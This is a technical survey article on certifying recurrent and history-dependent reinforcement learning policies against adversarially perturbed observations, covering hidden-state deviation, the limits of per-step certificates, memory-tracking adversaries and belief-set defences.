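# Certifying recurrent and history-dependent policies against perturbed observations

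## How a perturbed observation enters an agent's memory

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns this rule from rewards, and the policy is usually a neural network. A small, well-chosen change to a network's input can change its output completely. Robustness certification means trying to prove that no change to the observations within a stated bound can alter the agent's action or push its reward below some value. This is simplest for a memoryless policy, whose action depends only on the current observation. A history-dependent policy also uses past observations, which makes it harder to certify because an error in one observation can stay in memory and add to later errors.

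### Partial observability

Suppose a car enters a long tunnel and loses its satellite signal. Its wheel sensors still measure its speed, but even a perfectly accurate reading of 20 metres per second can't show whether the car has reached the exit ramp, because it could be travelling at that speed anywhere in the tunnel. The navigation system has to calculate the car's position by starting from the last known position and repeatedly adding speed times elapsed time, a method called dead reckoning.

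This is a case of partial observability, in which the environment has a true state (here position and speed) and the agent's observation does not fully determine it. With a camera, the missing part is speed instead of position, since, as *Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks* (2015) points out, a still image of a moving scene carries no information about velocities. A standard test problem closely resembles the tunnel. In *POPGym*, a collection of tasks for agents with memory, Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues (2023) removed the positions from the observation in the classic exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart, so the agent has to work them out by summing velocities. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, built a visual version in which the cart and pole vanish after the first frame, and only two arrows remain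 to show how fast each is moving.

The usual formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). At each step t, the environment is in a state s_t, and the agent receives an observation o_t drawn from a distribution that depends on s_t. The agent takes an action u_t and collects a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on s_t and u_t. If every observation identified the state, a memoryless policy could do as well as any other. Otherwise, the best action may depend on the whole history of observations and actions. That history grows at every step, so a practical agent has to compress it.

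### Three forms of memory

The most common compression is a recurrent network. It carries a vector h_t, the hidden state, from one step to the next and updates it with each observation:

h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)

The policy then chooses its action from h_t. Many designs also count the agent's previous action as part of o_t. In the simplest recurrent network, f multiplies the old hidden state and the new observation by fixed matrices, adds the results and passes the sum through a squashing function. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds gates, which are multipliers between 0 and 1 that set how much of a stored value to keep, how much new input to add and how much to pass on. A gated recurrent unit, or GRU, has one gate that mixes the old hidden state with a newly computed candidate and another that sets how much of the old state goes into that candidate. More recent designs often drop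 the nonlinearity from the recurrent step. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) studies memories of the form h_t = A·h_{t-1} + φ(o_t), where A is a matrix and φ is a learned encoder. These memories train much faster because a computer can process many time steps in parallel.

A second approach stores the observations themselves. A window of length m holds the latest m observations, (o_t, o_{t-1}, …, o_{t-m+1}), and drops the oldest as each new one arrives. When the observations are video frames, this is called frame stacking. Attention, the mechanism behind transformers, takes a weighted average of stored entries, with weights that depend on the current input. If the store has a fixed size, it is also a window. A false observation leaves such a window after m steps, but by then it has been an input to m decisions,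 and any wrong action among them has already changed the true state. Long windows are also hard to learn from. Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, note that the difficulty of learning general functions of a window grows exponentially with m.

The third form is a belief, a probability distribution over the states that fit the history. (Some methods keep only the set of possible states, without probabilities.) Bayes' rule gives the update. For each state s,

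b_t(s) ∝ P(o_t | s) · Σ_{s'} P(s | s', u_{t-1}) · b_{t-1}(s')

The sum applies the environment's dynamics to the old belief, the first factor weights each state by how probable it makes the new observation, and ∝ means the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. The belief contains everything in the history that matters for choosing the best action. But calculating it exactly takes too much computation in most problems of interest, which is why, according to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), deep reinforcement learning uses a learned summary vector instead.

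Like the recurrent network's memory, the belief b_t is computed from its previous value and the latest observation. A false observation multiplies b_t by a wrong factor, and the next update starts from the resulting belief.

### The adversary and its budget

The standard adversary in this literature changes only the agent's observation. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defined the model for fully observed problems. In true state s, the adversary shows the agent another state ν(s) from an allowed set B(s). The agent acts on ν(s), but the environment continues from s. For example, a car might hit a wall because it planned its route from a slightly wrong GPS position. In a partially observed problem, the adversary replaces o_t with o_t + δ_t, and the agent updates its memory with the altered value.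 The perturbation doesn't change the current true state, but it can change the agent's action, and through that action, later states and observations.

A POMDP allows noisy observations, but Zhang and colleagues explain that it does not cover adversarial perturbations. It fixes the probabilities of the observations in advance, whereas an adversary picks the worst allowed value each time. Noise partly cancels over many steps, but an adversary can choose errors that do not cancel.

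Without a bound the problem would be trivial, because an adversary could show the agent anything. A per-step budget limits each perturbation separately, ‖δ_t‖ ≤ ε at every t, which suits a sensor with a known tolerance. A total budget limits the whole episode. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, require

√(‖δ_1‖² + ‖δ_2‖² + …) ≤ B

and let the adversary spend B as it likes, in response to everything that has happened so far. In the video game Pong, for example, it can save its budget for the moments when the ball nears the paddle. With B = 1 it may make one perturbation of size 1, or a hundred of size 0.1, since √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, allow other ways of adding up the sizes, including plain addition.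 A figure for one kind of budget means little under the other: a per-step limit of 0.1 over 10,000 steps permits a total of 10 by the formula above.

A certificate is a proof that some property holds for every perturbation within the budget. Attacking an agent in an experiment gives weaker assurance, because a failed attack leaves open that a better one exists; Li and colleagues describe certification as a way out of the repeated game between attackers and defenders. The certified property can be one of several:

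- A per-step certificate proves that the action at one step does not change for any allowed perturbation of the current observation.
- A whole-history certificate proves that the action at one step does not change for any allowed perturbation of all observations up to that step.
- An episode certificate gives a proven lower bound on the reward or safety of a whole episode under attack. In the version of Kumar and colleagues, the expected total reward stays above a stated threshold whatever the adversary does within B, even if some individual actions change. Li and colleagues bound a risk-averse measure instead, which also marks a policy down for variable returns.

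For a memoryless policy and a given sequence of clean observations, per-step and whole-history certificates are equivalent, because earlier observations don't directly affect the action. They are not equivalent for a policy with memory. In either case, failure to certify an action doesn't prove that an attack exists, because the method's bounds may be too loose to rule one out.

### A memory of one number

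The smallest example of a recurrent memory holds a single number and updates it by

h_t = a·h_{t-1} + x_t

where x_t is the observation and the weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the past to keep. With a = 1 this is the car in the tunnel: x_t is the distance covered in one second according to the wheel sensors, and h_t is the distance from the entrance.

Suppose that an adversary adds an error δ_t of at most 0.1 to each observation. Let d_t be the gap between the memory under attack and the memory under clean observations. Its size is the hidden-state deviation. Subtracting one update from the other gives

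d_t = a·d_{t-1} + δ_t, with d_0 = 0

The true observations have cancelled out, so the gap is the same whatever the agent really observed. (That convenience belongs to linear memories and disappears in an LSTM or a GRU.) Unrolling the recursion shows every past error still present, discounted by its age:

d_t = δ_t + a·δ_{t-1} + a²·δ_{t-2} + … + a^(t-1)·δ_1

The sum is largest when all the errors equal 0.1 and share a sign. It is then a geometric series, so

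|d_t| ≤ 0.1·(1 − a^t)/(1 − a) for a < 1, and |d_t| ≤ 0.1·t for a = 1

The adversary can reach this bound, so no better one exists.

| Weight a | Largest deviation after 20 steps | After 100 steps | In the long run | Left of a single error of 0.1 after 20 further steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.012 |
| 0.99 | 1.82 | 6.34 | 10 | 0.082 |
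| 1 | 2.00 | 10.00 | no limit | 0.1 |

If the car's speed readings are always 0.1 metres per second too high, its estimated position is 10 metres off after 100 seconds. Random errors of the same size, equally likely to be positive or negative, would typically leave it about 1 metre off, because their sum grows with the square root of time. When a is above 1, the memory amplifies old errors. With a = 1.1, a single error of 0.1 grows to 0.67 after 20 steps.

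If the agent turns left when h_t is above a threshold and right when it is below, a whole-history certificate for its action exists exactly when the clean h_t is further from the threshold than the largest possible deviation. With a = 0.5, a margin of just over 0.2 is always enough. With a = 1, the agent needs a margin of more than 10 after 100 steps, and the required margin grows with every further step, even though the sensor is no less accurate. A memoryless policy that applied the threshold to x_t would need a margin of only a little over 0.1.

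An adversary with a fixed ℓ2 budget for the whole episode can still move a long memory far by making many perturbations that are each too small to matter alone. With B = 0.1, a single perturbation that uses the whole budget moves the memory by 0.1. If the adversary instead spreads the budget over 100 steps, at 0.01 each, a memory with a = 1 adds the perturbations up to a deviation of 1.0. With a = 0.5, the deviation cannot exceed about 0.12, however the adversary divides the budget.

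Part of this growth is only scale, since a larger a also makes the clean values of h_t larger. Eberhard and colleagues use the same memory in averaged form, h_t = a·h_{t-1} + (1 − a)·x_t, where errors of at most 0.1 change the memory by at most 0.1. But averaging also shrinks the trace of each genuine observation. In their main example, the T-maze, a signal at the start of a corridor indicates which way to turn at the far end, and its trace has faded by the time the agent gets there. They prove that, for observations coded as separate categories, two memories whose last m observations agree are at most √2·a^m apart. The closer two memories are, the steeper a function must be to distinguish them, and that steepness can also magnify errors.

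Forgetting therefore does not solve the problem when the task depends on an old observation. Suppose 20 perturbed steps follow an observation of size 1. With a = 0.9, the observation's trace shrinks to 0.12, while the later errors can add up to 0.88, about seven times as much. With a = 1, the trace stays at 1 and the errors can reach 2.0, twice as much. The longer memory has a larger deviation but a better ratio of signal to error. The shorter memory does better when recent observations are enough.

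Designers have both raised and lowered the weight a. The original LSTM of 1997 kept its stored value with a fixed weight of 1 so that information could survive over long gaps. A forget gate followed in 2000 to let the network flush that value, according to *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015). Most research on agents' memory has since aimed at better retention and stability, according to *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), though some designs deliberately let their traces decay exponentially. When the weight is below 1, any two memories fed the same inputs approach each other at a geometric rate. This property, called contraction, keeps the deviation in the table bounded.

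How far below 1 the weight can go depends on the environment. Zhao and colleagues found that the less random the environment is, the closer the eigenvalues of A (the matrix counterpart of a) must be to magnitude 1. In the extreme case, where states follow one another in a fixed cycle, they show that the logarithm of the exact belief, before rescaling, is a running sum of the evidence from each observation, with no discount for age. The evidence from a false observation therefore stays in the sum at full weight.

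## Why certificates for memoryless policies do not carry over

Most certification methods in reinforcement learning are designed for memoryless policies. As recently as September 2026, Li and colleagues defined a policy as a map from the current state to a distribution over actions. Applied unchanged to a recurrent policy, such a method can give a valid certificate at every step of an episode even though an adversary who stays within the certified bound can still make the policy fail the episode.

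### What a per-step certificate checks

Many agents in this literature use a Q-network, which gives each action a score that estimates the reward to follow. The agent takes the action with the highest score, a*. To certify that choice in state s, Zhang and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, compute for every other action a an upper bound u_a such that

Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ≤ u_a for every ŝ in B(s)

where B(s) is the set of observations the adversary may show. If no u_a is above zero, no other action can overtake a*. The bounds come from convex relaxation, which replaces each nonlinear part of the network with simpler functions that enclose it.

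Tests of this method used four Atari games, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and an adversary who could change each pixel by up to 1/255. For networks trained to keep the bounds low, the certificate covered every action in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% of actions in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. It covered no actions for ordinary networks or for networks trained against perturbations found by gradient search. One of the networks trained with gradient search kept a perfect score of 21 in Pong under attack, but the bounds were too loose to certify any of its actions.

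Later methods reach the same kind of guarantee differently. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, use a 1-Lipschitz network, meaning that if no input number changes by more than ε, no action's score changes by more than ε. The top score can fall by ε while the runner-up rises by ε, so the chosen action stays the same if the gap between them is more than 2ε. With scores of 3.0 and 2.5, the action is safe against any change below 0.25. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, compute an interval for each action's score and penalise overlaps during training, most heavily between actions whose scores differ a lot. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, average the scores over random noise and derive a safe radius from the averages.

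In the earlier paper *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Lütjens, Everett and How built an agent that runs the check as it acts. The agent considers every true state that could have produced the observation it received, and takes the action with the best guaranteed score.

All of these methods treat the current observation as the policy's only input. A certificate also covers only the states that someone has checked. Zhang and colleagues could not certify every possible start even in Pong, because there are too many to enumerate. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the usual term "certified defense" for their training method because such methods give no certificates on unseen data.

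The theory in the 2020 paper also assumes an adversary whose perturbation depends only on the current state. The per-step certificate holds without this assumption, since it covers every allowed perturbation, however the adversary picks it.

### The input that the check holds fixed

The update f of a recurrent policy has two inputs, the old hidden state h_{t-1} and the new observation o_t. A per-step check varies o_t within its bound but holds h_{t-1} fixed, and the natural choice for h_{t-1} is its value from a clean run. Under attack, earlier perturbations have already changed h_{t-1}, and the check does not cover the changed value.

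The one-number memory h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t shows the failure. Suppose the agent drives straight while h_t is below 1 and turns once h_t reaches 1. The memory starts at 0, every clean observation is 0, and the adversary may add an error of up to 0.1 at each step. If h_{t-1} has its clean value of 0, the new memory must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, far below the threshold. The per-step certificate therefore holds at every step, and it would hold for any error below 1. But if the adversary adds 0.1 every time, the memory reaches 0.9 after nine steps, and the tenth error makes the agent turn.

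If the memory is instead h_t = 0.8·h_{t-1} + x_t, the per-step check gives the same interval, −0.1 to 0.1, but the deviation never exceeds 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5, so the agent never turns. The per-step check therefore does not distinguish the safe memory from the unsafe one. The table gives the error size below which the action cannot change, first according to the per-step check and then when the adversary may perturb every step so far.

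| Memory | Per-step check, at any step | All observations perturbed, step 1 | Step 10 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| h_t = 0.8·h_{t-1} + x_t | 1 | 1 | 0.224 | 0.2 |

Running the check inside the agent, using its actual memory, doesn't fix this. During the attack on the first memory, the agent receives 0.1 at each step and considers true observations from 0 to 0.2. The check fails at steps 9 and 10, when the possible values of h_t fall on both sides of the threshold. From step 11 they are all at or above 1, so the check passes again, but now it certifies turning. In a 100-step episode, the agent would certify 98 of its actions, and 91 of the 100 would be wrong.

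The missing quantity is the effect of the old memory on the new one. Suppose that moving h_{t-1} by one unit moves h_t by at most L_h, and that moving o_t by one unit moves it by at most L_o. The hidden-state deviation d_t then satisfies

d_t ≤ L_h·d_{t-1} + L_o·ε

A per-step check in effect sets d_{t-1} to zero and uses only L_o. Both memories above have L_o = 1 and differ only in L_h, which is 1 for the first and 0.8 for the second.

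For the same reason, a Lipschitz network of the kind Nie and colleagues use would not help if its limit applied only to the observation. If the limit covered the observation and the previous memory together, the new memory could move by no more than the larger of the two input changes, and the deviation could never exceed ε. The running sum violates this limit, because moving both of its inputs by 0.1 moves its output by 0.2.

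### Carrying a set of hidden states forward

A sound check has to replace the single clean memory with all the memories that the adversary could have produced. Start from H_0, which contains only the initial hidden state, and define

H_t = { f(h, o) : h in H_{t-1}, ‖o − o_t‖ ≤ ε }

where o_t is the clean observation at step t. If the policy takes the same action for every member of H_t, that is a whole-history certificate for step t. For the running sum, H_t is the interval from −0.1·t to 0.1·t, so the certificate holds up to step 9 and fails at step 10. With the weight of 0.8, H_t always stays between −0.5 and 0.5, and the certificate holds at every step.

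For a trained network, a verifier usually can't compute H_t exactly, so it carries forward a larger set that contains H_t. Bound propagation can compute this set one step at a time. The certificate remains valid because the extra members only make the test harder to pass, but they enter the next step's calculation along with the real uncertainty.

This construction relies on a per-step budget, which resets at every step regardless of what the adversary did before. Under a total budget, an adversary that has already moved the memory a long way has less left for later steps. Letting each observation vary by the full budget B would still give a valid certificate, but a very loose one. A tighter set would contain pairs, each with a memory and the budget used to reach it.

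An agent can also update the set of possible memories while it runs. If every perturbation is at most ε, each true observation lies within ε of the one received, so a set built around the received observations must contain the memory that clean observations would have given. In the attack on the running sum, this set is the interval from 0 to 0.2·t. It reaches the threshold at step 5, so the certificate holds for only the first four steps. Unlike the per-step check, this one does not later pass again and approve the wrong action.

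### From unchanged actions to an unchanged episode

The sets above are built around a recorded run without an attack. In the closed loop, actions change later observations, but the recorded observations still apply after an attack begins as long as every action stays the same. Suppose the policy and the environment are deterministic, the start is fixed, and the whole-history certificate holds at every step of the recording.

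At step 1, the true state is the recorded one, so the adversary can only show the agent an observation within ε of o_1. The memory therefore lies in H_1, and the agent takes the recorded action. Now suppose that the true states up to step t and all earlier actions match the recording. The true observation at step t is then o_t, the perturbed one is within ε of it, and the memory lies in H_t, so the certificate guarantees the recorded action. Since the environment is deterministic, the reward and next state also match the recording. By induction, the whole episode and its total reward are unchanged.

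The proof holds however the adversary chooses its perturbations, even if each choice depends on everything that has happened so far. Wu and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that, for memoryless policies, the total reward under attack equals the reward of the clean run if ε is below the smallest certified radius along a trajectory. For a recurrent policy, those radii have to come from whole-history certificates. In the running-sum example, the smallest per-step radius is 1, ten times the error that makes the agent turn.

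A random environment needs more than one recording, because a certified recording covers only the random events that occurred in it. Nie and colleagues show that if a memoryless policy has a certified radius of at least ε in every state, no adversary can reduce its expected reward. For a recurrent policy, the equivalent condition must hold for every history the environment can produce, and there are usually far more histories than states.

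The induction holds only until the first changed action. The environment may then move to a different state, where the true observation differs from the recorded one. The later sets H_{t+1}, H_{t+2} and so on are then centred on observations that never occur, so certificates that held for the recording no longer apply. This is why Kumar and colleagues certify the total reward directly.

The alternative is to follow every action the adversary might cause. With n uncertified steps and m possible actions at each, that takes up to m^n runs of the environment. (The appendix to the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues prints this as n^m.) Twenty such steps with two actions each can take about a million runs. At RoadRunner's certified share of 47.5%, a 1,000-step episode would have 525 uncertified steps and could take about 10^158 runs, again with two actions each.

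Wu and colleagues organise this search as a tree and reduce the computation by pruning branches and storing results. Oikarinen and colleagues follow only one branch, in which the agent always takes the lowest-scoring action that its bounds leave possible. The computation grows in proportion to the length of the episode, but it gives only an estimate of the worst reward, with no guarantee.

Memory makes the tree harder to search. If two branches reach the same true state, a memoryless policy will behave identically in both, so the search can reuse one branch's result for the other. A recurrent policy may have different memories in the two branches, so each branch must store a set of possible hidden states as well as a true state. The action that created the branch narrows that set. For example, if the running-sum agent turns at step 10, its memory must be exactly 1, but if it drives straight,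 its memory could be any value that is at least −1 and less than 1.

Zhang and colleagues prove a looser guarantee for policies that choose their actions at random, which still holds when the policy's behaviour changes slightly. The loss in expected reward is at most a constant α times the largest shift in the policy's action probabilities, measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, so that each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, α is 19,802 times the largest possible one-step reward. But the total discounted reward can vary by at most 200 times the largest one-step reward, so the theorem is informative only when the shift is below about 0.01. This guarantee, too, applies only to memoryless policies, because it compares action probabilities state by state.

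### Frame stacking

With frame stacking, the action depends only on the latest m frames, so a per-step check that lets all of them vary is a whole-history certificate. If the budget limits the change in each pixel, the same ε applies to the whole window. If it limits the Euclidean norm of each frame's change, the combined change can reach √m·ε, so a four-frame window needs twice the certified radius of a single frame.

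A check that varies only the newest frame repeats the mistake made with recurrent policies. Suppose a car compares its last two readings of the distance to an obstacle and brakes if the distance has fallen by at least 0.15. The true distance is constant, and each reading may be wrong by up to 0.1. If the check holds the previous reading at its true value, the apparent fall is at most 0.1 and the check passes. But if both readings can be wrong, an error of +0.1 followed by one of −0.1 produces an apparent fall of 0.2, and the car brakes.

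The window limits how far errors can build up. If an agent adds up its last m observations, each with an error of at most 0.1, the sum can be off by up to 0.1·m, however long the episode runs. With a threshold of 1, the largest safe window is nine observations.

Where the adversary intervenes also matters. An adversary who tampers with a sensor can alter each frame only once, and the altered frame then stays in the window. One who can rewrite the whole window at every step can show the same frame differently at different times. In the braking example, the sensor attacker can trigger the brake at most every second step, because the reading has to rise before it can fall again, while the window attacker can trigger it at every step. A certificate against the window attacker also holds against the sensor attacker, but an attack that succeeds on the window may be impossible at the sensor.

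In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained their Atari agents without frame stacking. The certified shares for Pong and the other games therefore describe agents that saw one frame at a time, and provide no evidence about policies with even a short memory.

### An adversary that tracks the agent's memory

For a fixed memoryless policy, the worst adversary solves an ordinary decision problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues explain in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) that its states are the true states of the environment, its actions are the observations the adversary shows the agent, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The adversary can choose each observation based on the true state alone because that state and the observation shown determine how likely the agent is to take each action.

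With a recurrent policy, the agent's response also depends on its memory. Let W(s, h) be the lowest expected reward the adversary can force when the true state is s and the agent arrives with memory h. If h′ = f(h, ô) is the memory after the agent sees ô, then

W(s, h) = min over ô in B(s) of Σ_a π(a | h′) · Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a) + γ·W(s′, h′)]

where R is the reward and γ is the discount factor. The shown observation now has two effects: it changes the current action, and it changes the memory that the agent takes into the next step. The pair (s, h) contains everything from the past that matters for the future, so the worst adversary can choose by this pair. Under a total budget, it also needs to know how much it has left.

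An adversary that chooses its perturbation from the true state alone can be much weaker than one that remembers earlier readings. In the braking example, the true state never changes, so a deterministic adversary without memory shows the same reading every time and the car never brakes. An experimenter who tested only this adversary would conclude that the agent was safe. An adversary that picks +0.1 or −0.1 at random triggers the brake on a quarter of the steps on average, and one that remembers the last reading triggers it on half of them.

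A search can also go wrong by looking for an immediate effect. Against the running sum, no allowed perturbation changes the action during the first nine steps, so a search that scores each perturbation by the current action scores +0.1 and −0.1 equally. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, describe a similar effect in a small example where the agent also adapts to the adversary. Against a memoryless agent, they expect the adversary to concentrate on the states where a wrong action does the most harm. An agent with memory can use earlier observations to work out which state it is in, which gives the adversary a reason to misreport states where a mistake does little harm. They argue this informally, since even that example is hard to solve by hand.

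The larger state makes the worst attack harder to compute. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attacker can find an optimal attack by planning in polynomial time. If the agent has memory, the planning problem must include it. This is manageable for a finite-state controller, whose memory is one of finitely many nodes. For example, 100 true states and 8 nodes give 800 pairs. But a recurrent network's memory is continuous. The LSTM agents in the 2021 paper have 64 units and carry two numbers for each, so in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot described by 17 numbers, the adversary's problem grows from 17 dimensions to 145.

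Zhang and colleagues therefore trained an adversary by reinforcement learning, and used an LSTM adversary against LSTM agents so that it would be powerful enough. Such an adversary can learn to track the agent's memory, but it isn't guaranteed to. Against an LSTM agent trained without any defence in HalfCheetah, it cut the average reward from 5,609 to −886, while the strongest of five other attacks cut it to 2,899. In Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, one of the other attacks was stronger, cutting the reward to 1,259 compared with 1,523 for the learned adversary, so the learned adversary was not the strongest possible.

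The HalfCheetah result doesn't show how much the adversary gained from memory. Against a memoryless agent in the same task, a learned adversary without memory also did far better than the other attacks, reducing the agent's reward to −660, compared with 489 under the next most effective attack. Testing a memoryless learned adversary against the LSTM agents would have separated the benefit of memory from the benefit of learning, but the paper reports no such test.

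## What theory says memory can do against a false observation

Memory lets errors build up, but it also lets an agent check each observation against earlier ones. A car that was 200 metres into a tunnel one second ago can't be 500 metres in now, whatever its sensor shows. How useful this check is depends on what the agent knows about its starting point, its own motion and the limits on the adversary.

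### No policy is best from every start

In an ordinary, fully observed decision problem, one memoryless policy is best from every state, and it doesn't need to act at random. Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove that neither statement holds in their model of perturbed observations, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. Their counterexample has three states in a cycle. In each state, the agent either stays or moves to the next. It earns 1 for leaving state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The adversary can make any state look like any other. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total reward can't exceed 100.

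The first four rows of the table are from their analysis. The fifth adds a policy with memory.

| Policy | Worst case from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave state 1, stay in 2 and 3 (best without an attack) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move once, then always stay | 100 | 99 | 0 |

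The first policy loses everything because the adversary can always show it a state for which it picks the wrong action. The coin-tosser ignores what it sees, so the adversary can't influence its actions, and no deterministic memoryless policy does at least as well from all three states. But the coin-tosser isn't the best policy from every state. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, a memoryless policy must always stay, and then it earns nothing from state 1.

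If the agent knows that it starts in state 1, it can use memory to earn the full 100 by moving once and then staying. Without memory, the most it can guarantee is about 61, by staying with a probability of about 0.9 whatever it sees. The agent only has to remember whether it has already moved, and the adversary can't alter that memory because it doesn't depend on any observation.

From state 3, however, the same policy earns nothing. Zhang and colleagues left open whether any history-dependent policy could be best from every starting state, and Kaplowitz and colleagues used the same example to prove in 2026 that none can. Such a policy would need to earn 100 from states 2 and 3 and at least 50 from state 1. To earn anything from state 1 when all reports are true, it must at some point move after seeing only state 1. When the agent starts in state 3, an adversary can create the same history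 by reporting state 1 every time. The policy may then leave state 3 and lose a reward, so it cannot guarantee 100 from that start.

Kaplowitz and colleagues also prove that a best history-dependent policy exists in finite problems with a known distribution of starting states. Finding it means solving a game, because the adversary can use history too.

The agent can be worse off when both it and the adversary use memory than when neither does. In a two-step game solved by hand, the agent acts, chance picks one of three states, the adversary shows either that state or one particular alternative, and the agent acts again. If neither side uses the past, the agent can secure an average of 0.25. If both do, it can secure only 0, because the adversary can choose how to lie based on the agent's first action.

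In the Atari game Freeway, memory recovered about three-fifths of the value that the agent lost to false observations. Kaplowitz and colleagues started the game at random from one of two screens similar enough for the adversary to make one look like the other, because from the usual start a fixed sequence of actions was optimal and false observations did no harm. Over 12 decisions, the agent's value was 0.857 without an adversary, about 0.759 when both sides were memoryless and 0.817 when both used history. The researchers' solver puts lower and upper bounds on the true value, 0.8166 and 0.8169 in the history case, but it only works for short problems. In tests on random games, every two extra steps multiplied the solving time by roughly 20 to 30.

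### Decoding a fixed adversary

The agent's task is easier if the adversary commits to a rule and never changes it. Under such a rule, the agent sees observation ŝ with probability ν(ŝ | s) when the true state is s. Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out that these are the observation probabilities of an ordinary POMDP. The agent can then use POMDP methods, and the best policies for POMDPs generally depend on history.

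For example, suppose an agent moves along a corridor, and an adversary reports cell 5 both when the agent is in cell 4 and when it is in cell 6. A memoryless policy has to treat the two cells alike. An agent that remembers being in cell 3 one step ago can infer that it is now in cell 4.

Zhang and colleagues tested this idea in a small gridworld with a target worth +1 and traps worth −1. The adversary could report the agent's position as any of the four neighbouring cells. The policy that was optimal without an attack easily reached the target on true observations, but it repeatedly hit a trap under the best attack. This policy was a table, not a neural network, so function approximation errors did not cause the failure. The researchers then ran a standard solver on the POMDP created by this adversary. The resulting finite-state controller had 8 nodes and earned close to the perfect reward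 under attack.

The controller was a response to one adversary, which had been designed to defeat the memoryless policy. An adversary designed against the controller might do much more damage. The gridworld result therefore shows that memory can undo a known attack, but it does not guarantee protection against an unknown one. For a controller this small, the worst case can be computed, because *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) proves that the worst-case adversary need only depend on the controller's current node, not on the whole history. Standard solvers also cannot handle large problems, so Zhang and colleagues used LSTM agents for their simulated robots. These agents did better under attack than memoryless agents when both were trained against learned adversaries.

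### Keeping a set of possible states

An agent can get a guarantee against every adversary within the budget by tracking which states are possible. Suppose it moves forward one cell per step along a line of numbered cells, and each position reading may be off by at most 1.

1. The first reading is 5, so the agent must be in cell 4, 5 or 6.
2. It moves forward, so it must now be in cell 5, 6 or 7.
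3. The next reading is 7, which allows cells 6, 7 and 8. Only 6 and 7 are on both lists, so the set is {6, 7}.

In general, if M_t is the set at step t, u_t is the agent's action and B(ô) contains the states within the error bound of a reading ô, the update is

M_{t+1} = {s′ : P(s′ | s, u_t) > 0 for some s in M_t} ∩ B(ô_{t+1})

The true state always stays in the set as long as the error bound and the model of the environment are correct. If the true state is in M_t, the next true state is among those reachable from M_t. It also lies within the error bound of the next reading, so it is in the intersection. This holds whatever strategy the adversary uses and however much it remembers.

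The update depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses the same kind of set, called a belief support, for ordinary POMDPs, where the update relies on the graph of possible transitions and observations.

Memory can only shrink the set, because M_t is always a subset of B(ô_t), the set that a memoryless agent must consider. In the line example, the adversary does best by repeating the same error. If the true cells are 4, 5, 6 and so on, and every reading is one too high, the agent always has three candidates. Any other pattern of errors rules out at least one of them. A constant error makes the deviation in the running-sum memory keep growing, but the candidate set in the line example doesn't grow, because each position reading puts a new limit on where the agent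 can be.

Speed readings don't do this. For the car in the tunnel, the set of possible positions widens every second. It still contains the true position, but memory alone can't shrink it.

### Choosing an action from the set

An agent that has such a set can choose the action with the best worst-case score over its members. Lütjens, Everett and How built an agent that does this for a single observation. Suppose that jumping is worth 10 in cells 6 and 7 but −10 in cell 8, while waiting is worth 2 everywhere. A memoryless agent with a reading of 7 has to allow for cell 8, so it waits. The agent above has ruled out cell 8, so it can safely jump.

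Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, build a learning method on this rule. During training, the learner has access to the true states and keeps a score Q(s, a) for each state and action. One training step works as follows:

1. A simulated attacker looks for the allowed observation that leads the agent to the action with the lowest score in the true state.
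2. The agent receives this observation and takes the action with the best worst-case score over its set (or, occasionally, a random action, to explore).
3. The environment returns a reward R and the next true state s′.
4. The learner moves Q(s, a) towards R + γ·Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent would take in s′ under attack.

Earlier methods such as SA-DQN, the Q-network version of the 2020 defence by Zhang and colleagues, choose actions from true states during training but from perturbed states once deployed. Sun and Zheng's agent chooses actions from perturbed states during both training and deployment.

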